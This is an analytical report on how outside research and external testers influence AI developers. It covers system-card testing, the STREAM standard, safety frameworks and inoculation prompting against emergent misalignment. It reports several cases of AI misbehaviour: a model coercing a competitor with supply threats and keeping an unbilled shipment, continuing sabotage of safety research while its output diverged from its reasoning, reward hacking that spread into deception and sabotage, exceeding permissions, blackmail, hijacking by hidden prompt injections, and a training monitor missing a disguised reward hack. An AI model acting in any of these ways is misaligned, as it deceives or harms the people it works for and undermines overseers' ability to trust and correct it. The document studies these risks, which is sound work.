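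OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests whether instructions hidden in web pages or files can hijack a model. Using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's collection, they estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, compared with 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal tests had also found Astra more robust, so this result supported what OpenAI already believed.

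### Three cases from the Mythos Preview card

Before testing Mythos Preview, Andon Labs had tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a simulated vending machine business, with results that Anthropic describes as somewhat concerning. For Mythos Preview, Andon used a version in which the three models ran competing machines at the same location. Andon told them that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year.

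According to Anthropic, the version of Mythos Preview that Andon tested did things neither of the other models did. It made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed it for.

Anthropic valued this evidence and regretted that Andon hadn't tested the final version. It expected that version to do at least modestly better because it had scored somewhat higher on related traits in other internal tests. That is a reasonable guess, but those tests generally didn't combine several models with long tasks, as Andon's did. Anthropic describes the finding in detail in the card but doesn't report any further response, such as a change to training, a new internal test or a delay.

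Eleos AI Research assessed the possible welfare of Mythos Preview. Its staff held 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of the model and ran automated tests. They found the model much less suggestible on welfare topics than the older Claude Opus 4. Its responses consistently included requests for three changes to the model: lasting memory, more self-knowledge and a weaker tendency to hedge.

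Anthropic reports only one change in connection with this work, a next-day correction to two sections of the card. The changelog has no description of the error, so readers of the corrected card can't tell whether it was important. The changelog does suggest that Anthropic had been working from an earlier version of the findings and that somebody noticed quickly.

Even the corrected summary leaves out an awkward result. Anthropic writes that Eleos "largely corroborates" its findings, including that the model's statements about itself tend to match its behaviour. But Eleos found that, for harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it would choose. For example, it claimed to prefer creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic does report this finding in full more than 30 pages later, but someone who read only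 the summary would think the two agreed more than they did.

The third case is the section headed "Other external testing", where Anthropic doesn't name its partners. They tested two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview to see whether the model would undermine AI safety research. It never did so unprompted. When the partners placed it partway through work in which such an attempt had already begun, the earlier version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output didn't match its reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

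Anthropic writes that it was disappointed by this but considers it a narrow weakness, and that the findings were generally consistent with its own. Anthropic doesn't attribute the fall from 12% to 7% to the test, and training that was already under way could have caused it.

Two months before the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card named UK AISI, Apollo and Andon in the headings of its external alignment tests, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, in headings on biology and cybersecurity. In the Mythos Preview card's alignment chapter, only Andon kept its heading. UK AISI may well have been one of the unnamed partners, though this is only a guess. The tests closely resemble the safety research tests that UK AISI later ran on Astra, and the section contains British spellings such as "behaviour" in a card that otherwise uses American ones. Anthropic doesn't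 explain why it withheld the names.

In its section on AI research abilities, Anthropic writes that it took the findings of METR and Epoch AI into account, but it doesn't report them. It then gives detailed results from partners it doesn't name.

The unnamed partners' hacking results are the most closely related to the release decision. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their simulated attacks from beginning to end, and it also completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulated industrial control environment. These results fit Anthropic's decision to limit the release, but Anthropic attributes that decision to its own testing, so the partners may only have confirmed an existing concern.

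### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is meant to make these reports more consistent. Its authors include staff from METR, Stanford University, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. METR and SecureBio build tests that developers use, so they have some interest in fuller reporting. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend.

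The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how its authors built and graded it, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. The score measures only reporting quality, so a developer could score well with a poor test or a dangerous model.

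Several of the criteria apply to borrowed benchmarks. A developer that runs only part of a test should give the original number of questions and explain how it chose the ones it used. Anthropic's account of Cybench nearly does this. It gives the original number of challenges, the number used and the reason for the difference, but doesn't identify the ones Anthropic dropped. A developer should also put all the required information in the report itself, so citing a benchmark's paper for its human scores, for instance, isn't enough.

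McCaslin and colleagues recommend that outside testers commissioned by a developer write the parts of the report they know best, such as how they built the test. They also recommend that the report identify the exact model version and any active safeguards. Anthropic's description of the model that Andon tested as "a previous version" would probably not meet this standard.

Some details are too sensitive to publish because they could help someone build a weapon or would reveal company secrets. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share such details with an independent body and print a statement from that body in the report. Anthropic did roughly the first half of this for one claim about Mythos Preview. It attributed the model's unusually fast progress to human research rather than help from AI, and wrote that it couldn't publish the evidence but had given external reviewers more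 detail. It didn't print a statement from those reviewers with the claim, so readers don't learn whether the reviewers agreed.

Developers should also report any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how much time they allowed to interpret the results before release. OpenAI's section on Apollo comes fairly close to reporting such disagreement, because it includes Apollo's view that its own results were weak evidence.

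STREAM would be less helpful for studying influence. None of its 28 criteria covers who ran a test, on what terms, or what the developer did differently because of the result, so a developer could get full marks without showing whether an outside test had changed anything.

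## What have safety frameworks taken from outside proposals?

Writing an outside proposal into a safety framework usually commits the developer to some kind of promise, while reporting a benchmark score doesn't. Three outside proposals appear in large developers' frameworks. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, proposed that developers should strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a set capability. The research organisation RAND proposed security levels for protecting models from theft. Academics and a government institute proposed that developers write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

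A proposal can contain an idea, specific levels or numbers, and a duty to act, and a company can adopt one of these without the others. Developers have mostly kept the ideas and often revised the levels, and Anthropic has also dropped much of the duty to act.

### Safeguards that rise with capability

In 2023, ARC Evals promoted a rule known as responsible scaling. Under this rule, a company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and commits to having stronger safeguards ready for any model that has them. Anthropic (2026) calls this an "if-then" commitment in its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, then the company should protect the model better against misuse and theft.

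METR and Anthropic each claim some credit for the rule. METR says it introduced the concept, and Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was the first from a company. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its own. That account doesn't mention METR, but it covers what Anthropic's policy led to, not where the idea came from. The two claims are compatible, and the order of events fits both. But both organisations are describing their own influence, and neither claim comes from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

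The companies express the rule in similar terms. METR's comparison of policies describes thresholds at which capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". This summary of the shared idea came later, so the first companies can't have drawn on it. Anthropic explained in version 2.2 of its policy that a threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". OpenAI promised not to deploy a model at its "High" level until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose "heightened risk of severe harm".

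The specific levels have been much less stable. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. The first version also called for testing every three months and for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous one. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy's web page that it finished one round of tests three days late and hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months and replaced the buffer with a more general requirement.

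In the same update, Anthropic demoted its threshold for autonomous replication, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would now only test more and prepare safeguards faster. METR still tested GPT-5 for a similar ability in 2025, and the AI company Magic lists autonomous replication as a threat in its policy. OpenAI put it on a list of topics that need more research.

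Some thresholds remain hard to apply after a company has chosen a number for them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined increase is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled one. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April, and in July it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

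The duty to act differs by company. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared in December 2025 required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has a table of thresholds that separates the company's own plans from what the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are in the industry column, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still ties safeguards to capabilities, but it has replaced most of the original numbers and turned much of the duty into a recommendation.

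### RAND's security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its safeguards. In 2024 RAND published a report on securing model weights, with a numbered scale of security levels. One level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions that are best at hacking.

At least three developers refer to RAND in their frameworks.

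| Developer | Wording | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Levels "in line with the RAND framework" | A recommended level for each capability threshold |
| Magic | Measures "based on recommendations" in RAND's report | Tighter security if its models prove proficient in dangerous areas |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" | A recommendation to the whole industry at two thresholds |

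Google DeepMind takes the most from RAND, including its numbered security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could give certain kinds of help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any team improving AI at Google, but adds that the whole AI field must adopt this level.

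Anthropic likewise recommends SL4 to the industry, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate top-level research. Its own plan for automated research includes "moonshot" projects, launched by April 2026, to look for better defences against the best-resourced attackers. Both companies recommend a demanding security level without promising to reach it alone. Google DeepMind had taken this position by December 2025, before Anthropic published version 3.0. Anthropic may have followed Google DeepMind, or the two may have reached the same view of what one company can take on alone.

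Magic's commitment has fewer numbers but is closer to an obligation. The company writes that it will make its weights extremely difficult to steal, at first for ordinary criminals and eventually for states. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, has its own four security levels, the highest of which is meant to stop thieves with state support. G42 doesn't mention RAND in the passages METR quotes, and its levels could come from RAND, Google DeepMind or neither.

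Anthropic also used RAND's report to argue against its own earlier policy. In February 2026 it quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. This was its example of how hard it would be for one company to put the strongest safeguards in place. The example is fair but supports only part of the argument, because RAND's remark is about SL5, whereas Anthropic now recommends SL4 and had never defined its own higher levels fully enough to be clearly committed to either. In a simple tally of references, both mentions would count as signs of RAND's influence, even though this one helped justify a weaker commitment.

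### Safety cases

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, according to a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper traces the formal practice of writing safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and reports that it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

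The path of safety cases from the older industries to AI is easier to trace than most. Clymer and others, and separately Buhl and others, proposed safety cases for advanced AI, and both groups cited their use in the older industries as a reason. UK AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers then wrote sketches and templates, some based directly on the work of Clymer and others. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to this research in their frameworks.

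In the change log for version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic describes its process for judging models and safeguards as "inspired by safety case methodologies". Google DeepMind goes further and, in the version of its framework that METR quotes, allows the external release of a model that has reached a threshold only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the safety case adequate.

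Feakins and colleagues think the AI researchers left out much of the safety case method. In engineering, a safety case begins when development begins and continues until the system goes out of service. In much of the AI research, it is an argument that a finished model is safe to deploy. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. Without that earlier work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without real scrutiny.

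Two of these authors work at an institute for safe autonomy and the third at a law school, and they argue for the methods of the safety assurance field. They also discuss research papers far more than developers' internal practices. Google DeepMind's policy, for instance, covers somewhat more of a model's lifecycle than they describe. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, it requires a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release, and it provides for updates afterwards. But the process still starts when a model reaches a threshold, so their main criticism applies to this policy too.

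Anthropic has kept the idea but largely dropped the name. Version 2.2 required it to write an "affirmative case" about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but it published a sabotage risk report anyway because it was hard to be sure.

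Under version 3.4, developers should make a "strong argument" at each threshold, and the term "safety case" appears only in the log of past changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks a lot like a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

The flexibility of safety cases seems to have helped Anthropic remove detail elsewhere. In version 3.4, it calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make, which someone must then judge. In the industries that Feakins and colleagues describe, safety cases are part of a system of regulation. Anthropic would like third parties to judge the arguments of all leading developers, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible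 Scaling Officer decide whether its own risk assessment is adequate. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

### Why twelve policies look alike

All twelve companies in METR's comparison have frameworks that include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine have capability thresholds. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven intend to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it.

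These figures probably make the policies look more alike than they are. METR records whether an element is present, so a firm commitment and a vague intention count equally. METR also helped create this kind of policy, and a company with a different approach to safety might look incomplete under its categories. METR does note some differences. For example, NVIDIA and Cohere focus on the risks of particular areas of use, while xAI and Magic rely more than most on benchmark scores.

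Some of the overlap could come from a common source, such as METR's early work or RAND's report. Google DeepMind and Magic both name RAND, so neither needed to learn about its recommendations from the other.

Companies also imitate one another, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account flatters Anthropic, but the mechanism is plausible, and a company that copied a rival to compete for recruits would have little reason to cite it.

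At least one shared phrase is probably too specific to be a coincidence. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic set a threshold at "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Magic's policy has "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". The wording alone doesn't show whether one company took the phrase from the other or both took it from somebody else.

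The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are another possible explanation. A company that had promised to publish a framework needed a document with the expected parts, whether or not it found METR's reasoning convincing. The promises can't explain Anthropic's first policy, which came out eight months earlier, but they may explain many of the later ones. This explanation may overlap with the others, since the people who drafted the Seoul commitments could have read the existing policies.

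By 2025 these influences were very hard to separate. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. All of them could draw on METR, RAND, the Seoul commitments and their rivals' policies, and some also faced new legal requirements. A company's use of capability thresholds is therefore weak evidence of where it got them, and a named source or an unusual phrase is better evidence.

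### The pause commitment before and after version 3.0

The most demanding requirement in Anthropic's original policy was to pause training if its scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. With version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

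Anthropic removed the general commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's website, calls this the policy's most significant update yet.

What remains is an appendix about competitors. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research:

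- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

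If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so, though any company can pause with or without a policy.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

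Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the level of risk unclear. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

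Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because weak definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would probably have found that kind of weakening much harder to notice.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI laboratories' safety promises worthless. thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

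One reply is that the commitment was never unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives the personal views of someone who seems to work at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy answers that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

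The reply is right about the text but doesn't answer the critics' main complaint. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive and rivals keep going, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because it thought that situation was likely.

The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better classifiers (programs that block dangerous content), and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve those safeguards under version 3.4.

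Someone who only counted references could easily miss the change, because Anthropic still names RAND's SL4 and acknowledges the influence of safety cases. METR's December 2025 comparison also lists Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, because the comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk. In his essay, he describes the company's recent measures as voluntary. He wants to slow AI development down, but still considers stopping or pausing it in general "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic can therefore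 pause without being required to, but it can also resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no written condition for judging whether it resumed too soon.

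## Has outside research changed how developers train their models?

Safety frameworks are public, so readers can compare their wording with outside proposals. Developers publish much less about how they train models, and readers can rarely trace a training method to its source. One fairly well-documented exception is inoculation prompting, which Anthropic now says it uses in training. The method grew out of a discovery in early 2025 about how bad behaviour spreads within a model.

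### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, Betley and others reported fine-tuning several models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that specialises in code.

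Betley and others also ran two comparisons. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the problem, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the conversation presented the code as educational. The change in the model's general behaviour therefore depended on the request as well as the flawed code, perhaps because an educational request gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing the code.

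Researchers then found the same effect with other narrow datasets. One consisted of examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reported some misalignment after training a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none after training on popular tastes.

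### How inoculation prompting works

The paper by Tan and colleagues is one of two from October 2025 that proposed the same remedy. The other, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, has the same main title. In both versions, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour, but only during training:

1. Start with a set of training examples, each made up of a prompt and a response. The responses teach something useful, but also something unwanted.
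2. Add a sentence to each prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave the responses as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered examples.
4. Leave the sentence out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues think this works because it makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Training makes a model more likely to give the responses in the examples. If the prompt already asks for flawed code, the model doesn't have to change as much to produce it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. It can learn to write flawed code on request without writing it for everyone.

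This may also explain the educational comparison in the earlier study. A request for insecure code for teaching purposes is already a kind of inoculation prompt, so Betley and others had in effect demonstrated the method before it was named. Both October papers make this connection.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a harmless example. They rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish, all in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 picked up both habits when trained on them. When they added an instruction to always speak Spanish to the training examples, the resulting model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

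They then turned to emergent misalignment. A single sentence telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three settings they tested: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. In the first setting, they kept writing insecure code, perhaps because the sentence described malice in general and didn't mention code.

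Two further experiments partly support the explanation. In one, a prompt that closely resembled a working one, but left out the part about errors in the code, didn't prevent misalignment. In the other, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob then worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice was much less effective than asking for capitals, and it isn't clear why.

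Wichers and colleagues tested the method on small open models, with a different bad habit in each of four tasks.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | What the training prompt asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Qwen-2-7B | Code that works only on that test | With two of four prompts, the model solved more problems properly than it had before fine-tuning |
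| Assuming that restaurant reviews that mention ambiance are positive | Llama 3 8B | Higher scores for those reviews | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | Treating the user's answer as correct | Most prompts reduced the habit, usually with slightly worse results on the maths task |
| Writing hostile replies to Reddit posts | Qwen-2-7B | A mean or harassing reply | Four of five prompts reduced hostility more than a safety instruction added after training |

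They also found a way to choose a prompt. The more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually works during training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions in the first place, so they couldn't rank the prompts.

The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The method also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave when someone explicitly asked them to. Both papers covered only training on fixed examples. In a separate paper the same month, Azarbal and others found that the method could also help in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for the result.

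### How far outside Anthropic was the research?

The two October papers differ in how closely their authors are connected to Anthropic. Tan and colleagues list affiliations with University College London, McGill University, UK AISI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit where most of them worked. Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation funded them. Tan and Warncke had also co-written the original paper on emergent misalignment, the problem for which their October paper offers a remedy.

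The paper by Wichers and colleagues is joint research. Two of its authors, Roger and Marks, worked at Anthropic, and others came from Redwood Research, the research centre Constellation, Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that they discovered they were testing the same idea as Tan's group, and that Tan suggested the name for it. Anthropic also credits Tan and colleagues with the name in its blog post on the paper. Tan and colleagues, in turn, thank Marks for his feedback.

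A related idea had appeared even earlier, in the July 2025 paper on persona vectors, which Anthropic counts among its own work. Chen and others reduced unwanted traits by pushing a model's activations towards those traits during training. In its blog post, Anthropic calls this a variant of inoculation prompting that changes activations instead of prompts. Owain Evans co-wrote both this paper and the emergent misalignment paper.

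It is therefore hard to say how much outside research contributed to Anthropic's remedy. Anthropic would probably still have learned of the method from its own staff and fellows if Tan's group had never worked on it. The case for outside influence is stronger for the problem itself, because the 2025 paper named it, demonstrated it simply and made a comparison that pointed towards a solution.

### The reward hacking study of November 2025

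The examples in the original study were artificial, since no developer would deliberately fine-tune a product on insecure code. Anthropic's next study examined something that happens by accident in ordinary training. The researchers taught a pretrained model to cheat on coding exercises by passing the tests without solving the problems. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic released the study on 21 November 2025 and that its 21 contributors included people from Redwood Research, so it was also joint research.

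The model also became dishonest in other areas. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment* lists sabotage of safety work, cooperation with hackers and reasoning about harmful goals among the results. Ordinary training on human feedback improved the model's behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved in coding and as an agent.

Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model in its instructions that reward hacking was acceptable, reduced misalignment at the end of training by roughly 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. These figures come from Particle.news, a news digest, so they are less reliable than figures from the paper itself. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models warned against cheating were the most misaligned. A warning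 may increase misalignment because a model that cheats despite it learns to disobey as well as to cheat.

In Anthropic's study, the model kept cheating but was much less likely to become deceptive or destructive elsewhere, whereas in Wichers and colleagues' coding task the cheating itself became less common. A developer that can't find every flaw in its training tasks might therefore still want to use the method to limit the damage.

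The Decoder also reports Anthropic as saying that it already used the technique in real Claude training, as a backstop in case it failed to detect some reward hacks. This was less than two months after the October papers. Anthropic's staff had helped to write one of those papers and would have known the results before publication, which may explain the quick adoption.

### What Anthropic discloses about its own models

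Anthropic confirmed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview system card, that it uses inoculation prompting as a "backup mitigation for misaligned generalization". It writes that this helps to protect against emergent misalignment when some bad behaviour remains in training. This is good evidence of adoption because Anthropic is describing something it did while training a particular model, and the passage is part of its argument that the model is safe.

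Anthropic doesn't cite anyone for the method in these passages. It credits the discovery of emergent misalignment only by linking to the paper, in a list of five ways a model could become misaligned. In that list, it names "Betley et al" only for a later paper on a different effect, so someone who searched the document for the surname would find that paper instead of the one on emergent misalignment.

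Anthropic cites no source when it mentions emergent misalignment. It also leaves inoculation prompting out of both the system card's section on training data and process and its account of the model's behaviour during training. A reader who didn't open the companion document could easily conclude that this research didn't influence how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic also used the research on emergent misalignment to test the automated tools it uses to watch for reward hacking and other problems during training. To see how much they would miss, it ran a key part of the system on several datasets from earlier papers on the subject and on a set of realistic reward hacks. This part reliably detected all of the datasets and about 90% of the reward hacks. Anthropic doesn't name the papers in this passage, although it revised the section three days after publication, partly to clarify which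 datasets it had used.

The monitoring system missed one of the reward hacks because an inoculation prompt had described that behaviour as permissible. A prompt that keeps bad behaviour from spreading can therefore also make it harder to detect, at least when the monitor reads the prompt and takes it at face value.

Later research seems to support Anthropic's description of the method as a backup. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and others found that after inoculation prompting, models can seem well behaved in standard tests but still misbehave when something in the conversation triggers it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to trigger misbehavior are those that put the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that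 some system prompts about code could bring the misalignment back.

There is also some doubt about how well the method handles realistic cheating. The LessWrong post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, apparently by someone who worked on one of the October papers, describes testing it on a dataset of realistic reward hacks. None of the prompts the author tried gave a clean reduction in misalignment. Anthropic's November study had a much better result, but with a different model and kind of training.

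Anthropic adopted the method, but it is a fairly small part of how the company tries to keep training safe. Anthropic relies more on checking its training tasks beforehand for flaws that a model could exploit, and on monitoring what the model does during training. It rates the protection from the whole process as "moderately strong".

### Did it spread because developers couldn't ignore the problem?

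Most safety research probably never affects how developers train their models. One popular explanation for why this line of work did is that it exposed a problem developers couldn't ignore, and that they then put their own much larger resources into solving it.

The November study fits this explanation well. Anthropic took an effect that outsiders had found in an artificial setting and showed that it could arise from reward hacking, a routine problem in training. It also saw some reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, and writes that it has "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects. If small amounts of cheating could make a model broadly untrustworthy, the company had an obvious reason to care, even if its only aim was to sell a reliable product.

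But developers don't always change their training when they know about a problem, sometimes because they don't have a good solution. Anthropic writes in its risk update that it has deliberately left some issues alone, such as whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied the causes closely enough to fix them in a principled way. It also took several months to develop a fix for models resorting to blackmail while working as agents.

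Inoculation prompting was unusually easy to adopt. Tan and colleagues point out that it doesn't require extra data, a new training objective or any changes to the model's internals. A developer only has to write a sentence and add it to the prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that using it on examples without the bad behaviour caused no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, though it made one model worse at following instructions. A developer therefore doesn't need to know exactly which examples are bad. Developers might have been much less willing to adopt a remedy that doubled the cost of training, however serious the problem.

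Personal connections probably also helped. Anthropic's staff commented on the competing paper, wrote papers with some of the same researchers and supervised fellows who worked on the method. Evans was also a mentor on the research on activation oracles, which are tools for describing a model's activations in words. An equally important finding from a group without such contacts might have reached the people who train models later, or not at all.

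The explanation is also hard to test because it starts from a success. A fair test would compare this research with other work that revealed equally serious problems but had no effect on training. Developers rarely say which papers they read and decided not to act on, so outsiders can't assemble that comparison group. The explanation seems plausible for why Anthropic studied emergent misalignment, but the personal ties and how easy the remedy was to apply explain at least as well why it adopted this particular method so quickly.

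Some changes to training have no obvious connection to outside research. When Anthropic's employees began using early versions of Mythos Preview, they saw the model take destructive shortcuts and exceed its permissions. The company then added several training tasks that penalise such behaviour. It writes that the most concerning behaviours came up in internal use, not in its test suite. A developer's own staff can therefore find problems that it can't ignore, and they see the model before anyone else does.

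### Why changes to training are hard to see

System cards contain very little about training. In the Mythos Preview card's short training section, Anthropic writes more about its web crawler than about everything it did to the model after the initial training. The card's long descriptions of what the finished model does cover the results of training, not the methods.

Commercial secrecy is one reason for this, since a detailed training recipe could help a competitor build a model, whereas a benchmark score helps advertise one. Anthropic discusses training at some length in the risk update, but it says in several footnotes that it has removed content to protect its intellectual property. Its technical staff can read the missing text, and the company plans to show it to some external reviewers, but other readers can't tell whether any of it concerns outside research.

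A training method also leaves less evidence than a benchmark or a commissioned test. If inoculation prompting works, the special instruction is gone by the time anyone uses the model, and the model behaves well. Better training data or fewer flawed tasks could have the same effect. Researchers might be able to look for the hidden triggers that the method can leave behind, but measuring the model's internal states requires access that customers don't have.

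Developers' disclosures about training are often in documents that few readers of system cards would think to check. For example, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog explains how the company changed its safety training after Claude 4. Nearly all of its training on refusing harmful requests had used chats in which the model had no tools. Adding tools to these chats and varying the instructions substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model worked as an agent, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. Anthropic also trained the model on AI-written documents that resembled ordinary web text, and the resulting improvement lasted through later training.

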